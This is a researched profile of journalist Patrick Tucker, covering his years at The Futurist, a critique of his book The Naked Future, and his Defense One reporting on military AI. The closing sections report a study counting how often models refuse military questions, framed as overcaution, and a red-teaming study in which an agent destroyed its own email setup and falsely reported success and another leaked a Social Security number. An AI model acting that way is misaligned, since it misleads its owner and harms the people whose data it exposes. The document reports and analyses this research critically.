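# Patrick Tucker's career from The Futurist to Defense One

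## His posts at The Futurist and Defense One

Patrick Tucker is an American journalist who writes about technology and national security. Since early 2014 he has worked at Defense One, a US defense news and events site, where he is now science and technology editor. Before that he spent about nine years at *The Futurist*, a magazine of forecasts and trends, and at its publisher, the World Future Society. He wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a book about using data to predict what people will do.

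Tucker started out partly as a fiction writer. He took a master's degree in writing at Johns Hopkins University, according to *Patrick Tucker, M.A.*, an old adviser profile from the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological catastrophe. In 2006 he won the Barry Hannah Prize for short fiction and the Eugene Walter Award for the Novel, according to *Patrick Tucker*, a speaker note from the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute. Subjects usually supply the text of such profiles themselves. Much of the available information about Tucker's career comes from notes like these, so a dated document from an employer is stronger evidence than several of them.

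### The World Future Society and its magazine

The World Future Society, founded in 1966, was a membership organisation for people who study possible futures, with an office in Bethesda, Maryland. Tim Mack became its president in June 2004. *Beyond the Crystal Ball*, a Washington Diplomat profile of the society under Mack, put the membership at more than 25,000 people in over 80 countries, including sociologists, corporate planners and students. The society had a staff of about a dozen, which probably explains why Tucker had two jobs.

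*The Futurist* came out every two months from 1967. Its editors took no position on what the future would or should be like, and the University of Michigan Library describes the magazine as aiming to be a "neutral clearinghouse of ideas". Its wide range of contributors included Isaac Asimov, Betty Friedan, Robert McNamara and Newt Gingrich. Edward Cornish, the society's founder, edited the magazine for decades and described its beginnings in *The Search for Foresight* (Cornish, 2007), a fortieth-anniversary memoir published in the magazine. In 2011 he handed the editorship to Cindy Wagner, who had joined as an editorial assistant about thirty years earlier.

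*The Futurist* had a general readership. In *That Was Now, This Is Then*, Wagner recalls store clerks, college deans, high-school students and military strategists among its readers. She says she told her writers to write with their mothers in mind, making the material clear without insulting their intelligence. Anyone who edited there for nine years got long practice in explaining technical subjects to nonspecialists.

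Each year the editors collected the magazine's most striking forecasts in a report called *Outlook*. Tucker's name appears at the end of the announcement of the 2013 edition (The Futurist, 2012), so he probably wrote it, or at least issued it. The first of the ten forecasts was that neuroscientists might soon be able to predict what people would do by monitoring blood flow in the brain. Others were that owners of parked electric cars would make money by selling power back, that households would feed their kitchen scraps to a tank of tilapia, and that the economy might become "increasingly jobless" even though there would be plenty of work to do.

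Most of these forecasts came from a named university laboratory or consultant, and the editors presented them as "conversation starters, not absolute predictions". They also credited earlier editions with having drawn attention to the end of the Cold War, the rise of the internet and the 2008 financial crash, but did not list the forecasts that had failed. That omission made for a flattering record at the magazine where Tucker learned to write about the future.

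### Editor and publicist

Tucker's earliest dated appearance in the society's papers is in a press release that The Futurist (2006) sent out on 12 October 2006. It lists him as director of communications and as the contact for editors who wanted a review copy of an issue on war and peace in the twenty-first century. The issue included essays by the strategist Edward Luttwak and the historian Andrew Bacevich.

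By February 2008 he was also senior editor and had written a long article for the March–April issue on artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can match human thought at all kinds of tasks, not just one. He interviewed Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, Rodney Brooks, who headed robotics at MIT, and the founders and chiefs of several small AI companies, including Steve Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems. He asked them when a human-level AI might emerge and how worried people should be about a rampaging killer robot. The Lifeboat profile has the interviews under the title "The AI Chasers".

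The Futurist's release for that issue, *FUTURIST Magazine Reveals Tomorrow's AI Revolution* (2008), names Tucker's interviewees and quotes his view. He was very likely still running communications, so the release about his article probably came from his own office. He made two arguments in it, which are slightly in tension.

Tucker was at first sceptical that narrow AI systems would add up to a general intelligence. He expected them to become better, cheaper and more numerous as computer processing became cheaper and more powerful. But the old problems about meaning and thought were "as palpable as ever", and nobody knew how to write a program that thinks like a person.

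Tucker then turned to the web, where people were putting their knowledge in blogs, news articles and technical reports, and building systems to sort and analyse it. Those systems were gathering more and more data about human civilisation. He suggested that this might hasten a day when a machine could take over any labor-intensive task, and perhaps govern or make art better than people do.

The second argument has held up much better than the first. Developers later trained large language models, AI systems that produce and interpret language, on just that stock of text, without having to settle the philosophy first. Tucker saw where the text was accumulating, though he did not foresee the method.

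His other work for the magazine covered a wide range of subjects. The Lifeboat list includes "The Nanotech Gold Rush", a piece on genetic selection and "superbabies", a review of J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*, and a short story, "Labor Day". Tucker edited a feature with the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity, the point at which Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence. He also interviewed James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and decline. He therefore had some acquaintance with the national security world well before he worked in it.

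As the society's spokesman, he was in demand as a futurist himself. The Lifeboat profile lists sixteen publications that quoted him as an expert on the future. Twelve are Canadian, including the *Nanaimo Daily News*, apparently because one or two syndicated stories ran in a whole chain of papers. Later notes about him omit most of the Canadian papers but keep *The Washington Post*.

By October 2012 he was deputy editor and still director of communications, and he was working on a book about big data and prediction for Current, a Penguin imprint.

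### The move to Defense One

In May 2013, Atlantic Media, the publisher of *The Atlantic*, announced that it had hired Kevin Baron, a Pentagon reporter at *Foreign Policy*, as the first executive editor of Defense One, a new "digital-first" brand due to launch that summer (Atlantic Media, 2013). The company planned from the beginning to combine journalism with live events for defense leaders and the people who deal with them. Its Government Executive Media Group division, under president Tim Hartman, was responsible for the launch.

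In its first months, Defense One relied heavily on a few writers and on contributors from other Atlantic Media titles. Its *Science & Tech* listing for late January to mid-February 2014 has twenty items, including six by Bob Brewin and two by Tucker. Those two are the earliest with Tucker's name, and an older stretch of the listing, going back to late 2013, has nothing by him.

That puts his arrival at roughly January or early February 2014. He could have been in the job for some weeks before his first byline, so the bylines show only the latest date he could have started. An author note on the bookselling site AbeBooks, *Patrick Tucker*, is consistent with this timing. It lists him as both "technology reporter/editor" with Defense One and deputy editor of *The Futurist*, and it dates from before March 2014, since his book was still "due out" that month. The radio company iHeart uses the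 same text on a guest page. He seems to have held both jobs for a time, and by about June 2014 the Carnegie Council listed him as editor-at-large of *The Futurist*, a title that usually means an occasional contributor.

Three of Tucker's early stories at Defense One continued his old subject and could have run in *The Futurist* with different examples. His first, *DARPA Thinks the Future of Surveillance Looks Like Siri* (Tucker, 2014), came out of a Defense One webcast on privacy, big data and computing with Dan Kaufman, who ran the information office at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Days later, *How Big Data Could Help the U.S. Predict the Next Snowden* (Tucker, 2014) covered a plan by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, to keep a much closer electronic watch on intelligence workers in order to catch leakers like Edward Snowden. In April, Defense One's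 *Latest Stories* included a piece by Tucker on how open software and satellite pictures could have predicted the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

According to Wagner, the society's new management closed the magazine at the end of 2014, which also ended her time as editor-in-chief.

### Nine years as what?

Tucker was deputy editor of *The Futurist* for less time than his employer's website suggests. In a speaker note for its 2014 summit, Defense One described him as formerly deputy editor for *The Futurist*, "where he served for nine years", which most naturally means that he spent nine years at the magazine and ended as deputy editor. Someone later shortened this to "was deputy editor for The Futurist for nine years", the wording used on his Defense One author page, *Patrick Tucker*, in an undated Defense One speaker note, and in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Patrick Tucker*. These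 are copies of one sentence and count as one piece of evidence.

According to a longer note, GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Patrick Tucker*, he was both deputy editor and director of communications "for nearly a decade". GLOBSEC, a security think tank in Bratislava, used the same text for its 2023 forum.

| Date | Source | At The Futurist and the society | At Defense One |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | The Futurist | Director of communications | |
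| February 2008 | The Futurist | Senior editor | |
| Undated | Lifeboat Foundation | Senior editor and director of communications | |
| October 2012 | The Futurist | Deputy editor and director of communications | |
| Before March 2014 | AbeBooks | Deputy editor | Technology reporter/editor |
| 2014 | Defense One | Formerly deputy editor; nine years at the magazine | Technology editor |
| About June 2014 | Carnegie Council | Editor-at-large | Technology editor |
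| 2023 | GLOBSEC | Formerly deputy editor and director of communications, "for nearly a decade" | Science and technology editor |
| Later author page | Defense One | Formerly deputy editor "for nine years" | Science and technology editor |

According to the society's own documents, Tucker was senior editor in February 2008. He was writing for Defense One six years later, so he can have been deputy editor for at most six years, not nine, unless the society used the two titles loosely, as it might have in an office of a dozen people. The dated evidence confirms only about sixteen months in that job, from October 2012 to early 2014.

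Nine years at The Futurist is plausible. Counting back from early 2014 gives a start around the beginning of 2005, which is consistent with the October 2006 press release. Only the biographical notes support the starting year itself.

### The job at Defense One

The site has changed owners since Tucker joined. By October 2023 it belonged to GovExec, which also publishes *Government Executive*, *Nextgov/FCW* and *Washington Technology*. In February 2026, Defense One's online staff list had Hartman, who ran the Atlantic Media division behind the site's launch, as GovExec's chief executive.

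The newsroom is small, with seven journalists on the 2026 list, including Tucker. It grew for a while, and GovExec's *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join* announced four hires to cover the Pentagon and the service branches and to help manage an "expanding volume of original journalism". Of those four, only Hlad was still on the 2026 list with Tucker.

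Because Defense One has so few people, its technology editor mostly reports. One view of Tucker's author page shows twenty items from about two months in the autumn of 2024, or more than two a week. Seven of them concern AI or autonomous machines, or eight counting an Army plan for robot forklifts. The others cover quantum sensors, Iranian missiles, Russian meddling in Moldova, a new small cruise missile, and a study of whether immigrants are more willing than others to enlist. Defense One filed seven of the twenty outside its science and technology section. He covers a wider range than his title suggests, though he returns to drones and AI more than to anything else.

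Some of these stories also run on GovExec's sister sites. GovExec's *Patrick Tucker* page at *Government Executive* has twenty of his stories spread over more than two years, so the editors there take only a fraction of what he writes. They favour stories about the workings of government, such as cuts to the Pentagon's office for overseeing weapons tests, the confirmation hearings of intelligence and FBI chiefs, and White House rules on AI. The story on the AI rules ran under "Policy" at Defense One and under "Defense" at *Government Executive*. GovExec's *Patrick Tucker* page on the company's space site runs from 2025 into early 2026 and has plenty of stories on satellites and on Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, but also a fair number on aerial drones.

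In October 2023, GovExec promoted Bradley Peniston to executive editor and gave Marcus Weisgerber the additional role of editorial director, according to *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team to Better Cover the Future* (2023). Tucker remained science and technology editor, but GovExec gave him a bigger programme of events and "enterprise reporting" (stories that a reporter digs up himself instead of following the day's announcements) for 2024. The main part of the programme was Genius Machines, a quarterly series on how AI might change military operations.

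In the same announcement, GovExec called his coverage "essential reading", which is standard praise from an employer. It also listed the Genius Machines series among its new ventures, alongside a conference on defense acquisition and a forum on the Indo-Pacific, and it describes Defense One as a "digital and events media brand". Genius Machines was thus a product for the company as well as a subject for Tucker to report on. Such events need officials and executives as speakers, and they are largely the people he covers. The arrangement is common in the trade press and doesn't count against any particular story, but it means that some of his material comes from his employer's own events. Examples include his first Defense One piece and a later one on the Air Force Research Laboratory, based on remarks by the lab's technology chief at the Defense One Tech Summit.

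Tucker also appears on audio programmes, on television and at events. In Audioboom's audio interview *DOD dreaming of cyber, AI, hypersonic, quantum computing and more magic*, posted on 27 October 2021, he discussed the technologies the Pentagon was hoping for, including hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. He was a speaker at GLOBSEC's 2023 forum. In October 2024, he discussed news from the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army with his colleagues Sam Skove and Ben Watson on episode 164 of Defense One Radio, the site's podcast. His GLOBSEC biography also mentions regular appearances on MSNBC, Fox and CNN to discuss technology and security, but gives no dates.

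Tucker was still science and technology editor on the February 2026 staff list. His latest dated story in Defense One's *Science & Tech* (2026) feed, from 15 April 2026, is about Russian soldiers who surrendered to Ukrainian robots.

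## The Naked Future and its case about prediction

*The Naked Future: What Happens in a World That Anticipates Your Every Move?* came out on 6 March 2014, a few weeks after Tucker's first stories for Defense One. It is about forecasts for individual people, such as where they will be, whether they will get sick, and whom they will fall in love with. Tucker thinks these forecasts are coming whether people like it or not, and that people should learn to use them for their own benefit.

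*The Naked Future* opens with an imaginary text message. It warns you that as you leave work you will run into Vanessa, whom you dated eleven years ago. She will tell you she is getting married, the message says, and you should try to act surprised. You forget and congratulate her before she has announced it. Tucker writes that the technology and data for this already exist. He also admits that he invented most of the prediction apps in the book, which alternates between real studies and made-up scenes.

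Tucker spoke about the book in public for about a year. The Patriot Post's *World Future 2013, Part 2* (2013) lists him on the programme of the World Future Society's convention in Chicago that July. The column is a hostile preview, so it shows what the society planned, not what he said. In December he joined an online panel of the London Futurists, according to IEET's *The Naked Future* (2013). After the book was published, he gave a talk in New York in June, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *The Naked Future* (2014), and spent an hour on Washington public radio in July, transcribed in The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2014). In both transcripts he explains his evidence at length and sometimes garbles it.

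### From telemetry to a forecast

Telemetry means taking measurements in one place and sending them somewhere else. Tucker's everyday example is a hospital heart monitor, which shows a nurse down the hall each heartbeat as it happens. Phones, fare cards and office badges now send data about healthy people all day. He therefore argues that the world has moved from the age of "big data", when institutions held huge stores of records, to a "telemetric age".

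In the first chapter, Tucker recalls speeding down a highway in Fukushima in April 2011 when an alarm went off in the car. The driver pulled over, and a moment later a magnitude 6.0 tremor shook the road. Japan's network of more than four thousand seismographic stations had detected the earthquake's weak first waves and sent a warning before the destructive ones arrived.

Physics links the first wave to the second, but nothing as reliable links what a person does on Tuesday to what she does on Wednesday, so the next step in the argument relies on habit. Most people leave for work at the same time, take the same route and shop in the same places. They don't notice the pattern because they don't remember enough of it, but predictive analytics software with years of records can find an individual's pattern and project it forward.

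Tucker expects prediction to reach individuals as it gets cheaper, just as computers moved from university warehouses to the military and business and then into everyone's pocket. He writes that the balance of power will shift "somewhat" toward individuals, and that people must choose between using their own data and letting someone else use it.

### Health, policing and education

The evidence on health comes from a Twitter study by Adam Sadilek, a computer scientist then at the University of Rochester, and Johns Hopkins researchers. They used 4 million location-tagged tweets from about 6,000 New Yorkers, and first had to train software to tell real illness from figures of speech such as "Bieber fever". Tucker told the Carnegie Council audience that they could then predict 18 percent of the flu transmissions within the group, based on who had been near whom.

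Tucker called the Twitter study's result remarkable, and it is, given how many ways there are to catch flu. But the model missed more than four in five transmissions, and he gave no figure for how often it forecast an infection that never happened. In the book, he turns this research into a scene in which a school nurse calls in a boy whose chance of catching a bird flu has jumped from 10 percent to nearly 100. The Twitter study, as he described it, produced nothing close to that confidence. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, he raised a more realistic problem, a school with twenty children who each have a 20 percent chance of flu. About four of them would get sick, but nobody could say which, and Tucker said society had not begun to discuss what to do about it.

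Two of the eleven chapters in Tucker's *The naked future* (2014) are about crime, one on where and when it will happen and one on who will be involved. In New York he described what he called the victimology continuum, in which a person's risk depends on who they are, what they are doing and where. A drug dealer at work in a bad part of town ranks much higher on it than a homemaker in church. Police departments already forecast likely places for crime, and Tucker expected ordinary people to be able to do the same soon.

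In the summer before the book appeared, Chicago's police used an algorithm to draw up a "heat list" of roughly 400 people it rated most likely to be involved in violent crime, according to The Nation's *What Amazon Taught the Cops*. In policing, at least, the institution got the forecasts first. The list later grew to almost 400,000 people, by the count of Upturn, a research group that criticises such systems for relying on biased historical data.

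The publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises the book with the claim that scientists can guess how well you will do on a test before you take it. Tucker also told his New York audience about online courses, whose software can log every answer a student gives. A wrong forecast does less damage in education than in policing, though a teacher who expects a pupil to fail may well treat her accordingly.

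### Where will you be in eighty weeks?

The Vanessa scene depends on a phone that can forecast where people will be. In its 2014 blurb for Tucker's *The Naked Future*, the publisher went much further, promising that "your precise location at any given moment years into the future" was becoming an easily accessible fact. That claim almost certainly rests on one study, *Far Out*, by Sadilek and Krumm (2012). John Krumm was a Microsoft researcher. In his review for Reason, *Welcome to the Naked Future*, Ronald Bailey quotes the book's version of the result, more than 80 percent accuracy up to eighty weeks ahead.

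Sadilek and Krumm pooled 32,268 days of GPS records from 307 people and 396 vehicles. In the version of the model that yields percentages, they divided the map into triangles 400 metres on a side. They kept each subject's ten most visited triangles and grouped everywhere else as "other". They then represented each day as a row of numbers giving the probability of being in each of those eleven places during each of the 24 hours, the day of the week, and whether it was a holiday.

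Sadilek and Krumm used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce these rows to a few typical patterns, which they called eigendays. Ten eigendays were enough to reconstruct almost anyone's records with more than 90 percent accuracy. To forecast where someone will be on a Tuesday next year, for example, the model finds the mix of eigendays that best fits an ordinary Tuesday and picks the most likely place for the given hour. They trained the model on the first half of each subject's records and tested it on the second half.

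The model predicted the right place 84 percent of the time for people carrying GPS loggers. Wednesdays were the easiest days to predict and weekends the hardest.

But very few of those tests looked eighty weeks ahead. The average record covered only 46 days, so the average test period was about three weeks. Sadilek and Krumm's eighty-week result comes from a single subject with 162 weeks of data, and they report it as an error in kilometres rather than as a percentage of correct answers. The sentence in the book combines the accuracy of one test with the time span of another. The researchers encouraged this reading by claiming high accuracy "even years into the future" in their summary.

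"Precise" is also wrong, because a triangle of that size can hold several city blocks, and a correct answer of "other" means only that the person is somewhere unusual.

Tucker had been more careful in his 2013 article for MIT Technology Review, *Has Big Data Made Anonymity Impossible?* He gave the numbers of people and vehicles correctly and described the forecast as one of "approximate location", though he had already combined the two results. By June 2014 he was telling his New York audience about 3,200 days of recordings, or "like six years" of watching people. His figure was the total for all 703 subjects with a digit missing, and 3,200 days would be nearly nine years, not six. He said six years again on the radio. The longest unbroken record in the study lasted 1,247 days, or just under three and a half years. The publisher's current description of the book omits the location claim.

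The model also poses a difficulty for Vanessa, because it does well by keeping a person's strongest habits and filtering out the rest. It would be good at predicting that you will be in the office on Wednesday afternoon, which you already know, but it filters out events like a chance meeting with someone you haven't seen for years.

### The dangers, and who ends up with the forecasts

Tucker writes that predictability rises almost exactly as privacy falls, and that the threat of "creeping techno-totalitarianism" is real. He doesn't think opting out would help much. Reason recounts another of Sadilek's studies from the book, in which a person who never tagged a tweet with a location but had two real friends who did could still be found 47 percent of the time, to within 328 feet and twenty minutes.

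The notice for his 2014 South by Southwest session, *The Naked Future*, raised two of the hardest cases: whether the authorities could predict guilt before a person commits a crime, and whether they could legally quarantine someone who is still healthy but 99 percent likely to have a "superflu." Tucker had no full answer to either. He told the Carnegie Council audience that someone somewhere would eventually be arrested preemptively, and that he had no clear way to save China from predictive policing. He said much of his hope assumed a democracy and an economy in which start-ups can flourish.

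Tucker's main remedy is laws that protect people when they share data, as well as laws that protect the data. His model is the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers from using people's genes against them. He would extend that protection to all the data people create.

The argument depends most on individuals getting hold of these tools. At the same event, Thong Nguyen of the International Peace Institute asked why that should happen when governments and corporations have more money and much bigger data sets. Tucker replied that the big money is in selling to consumers, so start-ups will sell people useful versions of their own data. He mentioned Tictrac, a service that let users compare their email, exercise and social media records, but conceded that his prediction about start-ups was "somewhat of an article of faith". He also argued that institutions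 cannot keep data locked up because using it exposes it, as the National Security Agency found with Edward Snowden and the retailer Target found with its data breaches.

The second reason is weak, because customers don't gain a forecast when thieves copy Target's files on them. The first is better, but a start-up that sells you predictions about yourself still holds your records. Tucker's own example of farm insurance shows the difficulty. The Climate Corporation used weather simulations to estimate a farmer's future losses, plot by plot, and sent out cheques before the farmer had asked. The service was useful, but Monsanto then bought the company. Tucker said on The Kojo Nnamdi Show that he wasn't sure how he would feel, if he were a farmer, about buying insurance from a firm so quick to sue farmers over seeds.

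### What the reviewers made of it

Bailey, writing for a libertarian magazine, accepted most of the case. He thought Tucker had shown that the benefits would greatly outweigh the drawbacks, and he clearly enjoyed the dating and medical examples. But he objected that Tucker calls for more transparency from the police and other agencies and "doesn't really explore how that might be achieved". He referred readers to David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998), in which citizens can watch the police through the same cameras the police use to watch them. The complaint is fair, since Tucker's advice in New York went no further than subscribing to civil-liberties newsletters and writing to one's congressman.

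Nguyen also reviewed the book in The Global Observatory's *New Book Looks Beyond Big Data Into a Naked Future*, so the review and his question in New York come from the same critic. He accepted that the future would become more predictable and thought this could help prevent wars. He called the claim about a telemetric age "bold—though not airtight", thought the book traded depth for breadth, and doubted that the technology would ever be as complete as Tucker described. He worried most about policing, and asked what the old regimes in Egypt, Tunisia and Libya would have done with a method for predicting the Arab Spring.

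Nguyen also distinguished two ways for a forecast to fail. A false positive predicts something that doesn't happen, and a false negative misses something that does. His examples were Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and the return of violence to South Sudan.

A hypothetical example, not taken from Tucker or Nguyen, shows how much false positives matter for quarantine. Suppose a government tests a million people, of whom 1,000 are ill, with a test that is right 99 percent of the time for both the ill and the healthy. The test flags 990 ill people and 9,990 healthy ones, so only about one in eleven of those flagged is ill. The test's 99 percent accuracy is easy to mistake for a 99 percent chance that a flagged person is infected, and a quarantine law based on that mistake would lock up mostly healthy people.

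Publishers Weekly's review of *The Naked Future* (2014) called the book "fascinating and gripping" and expressed no doubts about it. The review states that each of us creates 1.8 megabytes of data a year, which is less than one ordinary song file, whereas the book gives 1.8 million megabytes. Even the book's figure is applied too broadly, because Tucker gave it in his magazine article for a typical American office worker but applied it in the book to "you".

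Tucker writes in *The Naked Future* that the world would have forty-four times as much digital information in 2020 as in 2009, but the amounts he gives, 35 and 8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), differ by a factor of only about four. The 2009 figure should almost certainly be 0.8. The review site Spirituality & Practice copied the numbers without correcting them.

### Forecasts that have come due

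The 35-zettabyte forecast for 2020 came from the research firm IDC. When a member of the New York audience doubted it, Tucker said it was probably conservative and offered everyone a drink in 2020 if he was wrong. He was right, as IDC later put the 2020 figure at about 64 zettabytes. A forecast he borrowed from Cisco, the network equipment maker, was less accurate. It predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, but Cisco later expected only about 29 billion by 2023. In the same talk, Tucker predicted that there would be ten times fewer cars within twenty years, by 2034.

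The education chapter opens with a fictional parent-teacher conference on the eve of the 2020 school year. In November 2020, San Francisco's school superintendent told parents in Matthews (2020), *Making the most of parent-teacher conferences*, that conferences would be virtual that year because of COVID-19. Although the pandemic doesn't test whether software can predict a child's marks, it is a hard test for forecasts of where people will be. A model trained on an office worker's movements up to the end of 2019 would have predicted that she would be at her desk in April 2020.

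## His reporting on military AI

Most of Tucker's stories on military AI start from something small and recent, such as a grant, a conference remark or a new product. He cites a few research papers and one or two officials, often unnamed, and then says what he thinks the news means.

In an early example, Tucker (2014) reported that the Office of Naval Research would give researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown $7.5 million over five years to explore how to build a sense of right and wrong into autonomous robots. The story came out on 13 May, and the modest grant was newsworthy because the United Nations was discussing the same subject that week.

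Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* picked up Tucker's story and asked how a robot should choose between two competing moral claims. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave a modest answer to that sort of question in the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*. He said he didn't know how to program a robot to be good, but he could build in constraints that would make it refuse in certain circumstances. Arkin wanted a machine that could refuse, but by 2026 Tucker was covering people who treat refusal as a defect.

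In 2023 Tucker wrote about Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who had said he was "scared to death" of ChatGPT. Martell worried that people would believe it even when it was wrong, because it writes fluently and with authority. Within three years the US military was using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in real operations.

### How long would it take to replace Claude?

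Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, got a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Tucker heard the Pentagon's case at an Amazon Web Services event in Florida and reported it in Defense One on 18 February 2026. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told investors there that the department had signed all four contracts "without a lot of specificity". It now wanted to use the models to build AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little prompting. Michael feared that an agent would stop working in the middle of an operation because of its maker's safeguards.

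Michael also said that the Pentagon still followed the AI ethics principles it had adopted in 2020. Tucker reported the assurance, but added that the Pentagon questions the meaning of "responsible AI" in its new AI strategy. He had been blunter two weeks earlier, on 3 February, when he wrote in his own voice that the Pentagon was "de-emphasizing, if not abandoning, the ethical use of AI". He cited the January strategy, in which the Pentagon left out the 2020 principles and told officials to put "any lawful use" into their AI contracts. He also pointed out that the department had replaced several of its top military lawyers, which matters because a promise to stay within the law depends a good deal on who is free to say what the law is.

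Defense One published his *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) on 26 February, the day before a Pentagon deadline. The Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to take the company's product without permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

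Tucker's unnamed sources said it could be three months or longer before the military again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks. Later in the article, they said replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer, and Tucker did not reconcile the two figures. A defense official was more hopeful and expected more frontier models (the most capable ones) on the Pentagon's own AI site before summer.

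Tucker explains well why replacing Claude would take so long. Staff would have to rework the data they feed into the model, figure out how to share information with intelligence agencies that also use Claude, and test whether the replacement behaved as expected. Claude was the first model on the classified networks partly because it was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud computing.

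A long replacement time suited Anthropic's side of the argument, and some of the sources sound sympathetic to the company. But later reports mostly support them:

- President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026).
- The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
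- A government contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The time estimates vary because they cover different tasks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that a technician can swap one model for another in minutes. Retraining the people who rely on the old one takes far longer.

Tucker described Claude as one of two large generative models on classified networks and the only frontier model there, while Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) calls it the only model in the military's classified systems.

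### Small models for soldiers

On 8 March, Tucker wrote in Defense One about start-ups that build AI for the military. He argued that the Anthropic dispute had exposed a gap between the tools big companies make for everybody and what soldiers need, which is a model that has some knowledge of war, flags uncertain answers and keeps working when an enemy cuts the connection to the cloud.

Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, had just raised $32 million for his company, Smack Technologies. He told reporters that models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space needed to work out which munitions must be where and when. "There is no training set for World War Three," he said, so a developer needs people with combat experience. Jason Rathje of webAI talked about control over the model, the data and the hardware. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who invests in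 such firms, conceded that none of them would beat the big models on reasoning tests. But he argued that a model 85 percent as capable that runs at the front is worth more than a better one in a data center you can't reach.

All these people sell small models or invest in them. Tucker clearly identifies them, but he cites no independent tests of their products and quotes nobody from the big companies responding to Markoff's claim about what Claude can't do.

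The most interesting passage is about OpenAI, which had just agreed to put its models on classified networks. Its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, said the contract limited the company to supplying its models through the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons or sensors. OpenAI called this a safeguard when it announced the deal, while Tucker treats it as a tacit admission that big models don't work on the battlefield. Both readings can be right, but Tucker doesn't discuss the fact that a small model that runs without a connection removes the barrier Mulligan was relying on.

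### WarClaw and the 98 percent

On 1 April, he reported in Defense One on WarClaw, a new agent from the start-up EdgeRunner AI. WarClaw searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. The company's founder, Tyler Saltsman, told him that agents built on the big companies' models pose a particular risk to the military. Tucker himself added that recent scholarship backs the claim, but none of the three papers he cited supports it as well as he suggested.

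The most striking figure is that well-known models reject commanders' orders "some 98 percent of the time". Tucker discloses that Saltsman co-wrote the paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), but doesn't mention that all twenty authors work at EdgeRunner.

FitzGerald and colleagues asked Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that an AI model might treat as unsafe. They put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones, and sorted the replies into categories such as answers, refusals and evasions. The researchers questioned chatbots and did not give orders to agents. The veterans also chose the questions because models were likely to refuse them.

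The 98 percent figure is for the worst model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The median public model still refused about 65 percent of the questions. The table's two columns leave out evasions and blank replies, so they don't always add up to 100.

| Model | Refused (%) | Answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI GPT 5.2 | 95.2 | 4.2 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3 | 38.0 |
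| Anthropic Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1 | 39.2 |
| Anthropic Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 66.7 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 33.8 | 63.7 |

The test results were nearly the opposite of what a reader of Tucker's story would expect. EdgeRunner's 20B model refused almost as often as the worst public model. It is a military version of a small OpenAI model that refused 97 percent of requests, so the military training had barely changed its behaviour on this test. EdgeRunner Medium did much better, but it refused about as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose Chinese model, beat it on both measures.

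How often models refuse depends heavily on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, covers topics such as rules of engagement and the handling of detainees, and models seldom refused its questions outright. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine, or 1.7 percent. The test's developers still take refusals seriously, because the few they saw tended to come in high-stakes situations.

Tucker credits the second paper to scientists "from Harvard, MIT, and others" and dates it to March. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, and more of its researchers are at Northeastern University than anywhere else, though fewer than half. They gave agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

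In one failure, an agent promised to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it wiped its own email setup and reported success, though the message was still in the owner's online mailbox. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the whole email containing it. In other cases, the agents refused improper requests, such as one to help forge an email.

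Tucker quotes the list of failures accurately, but he introduces the research as showing dangerous behaviour "even in benign settings", when much of that behaviour came from people deliberately attacking the agents. Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. They also looked for problems that arise when a developer gives a model memory, tools and authority. WarClaw is also an agent, and they did not test whether a military model would do better.

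Tucker wrongly attributes the third paper, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), to Cornell University. Its sole author is at the University of Cambridge. Cornell has long run the preprint server that hosts the paper, which probably explains the mistake.

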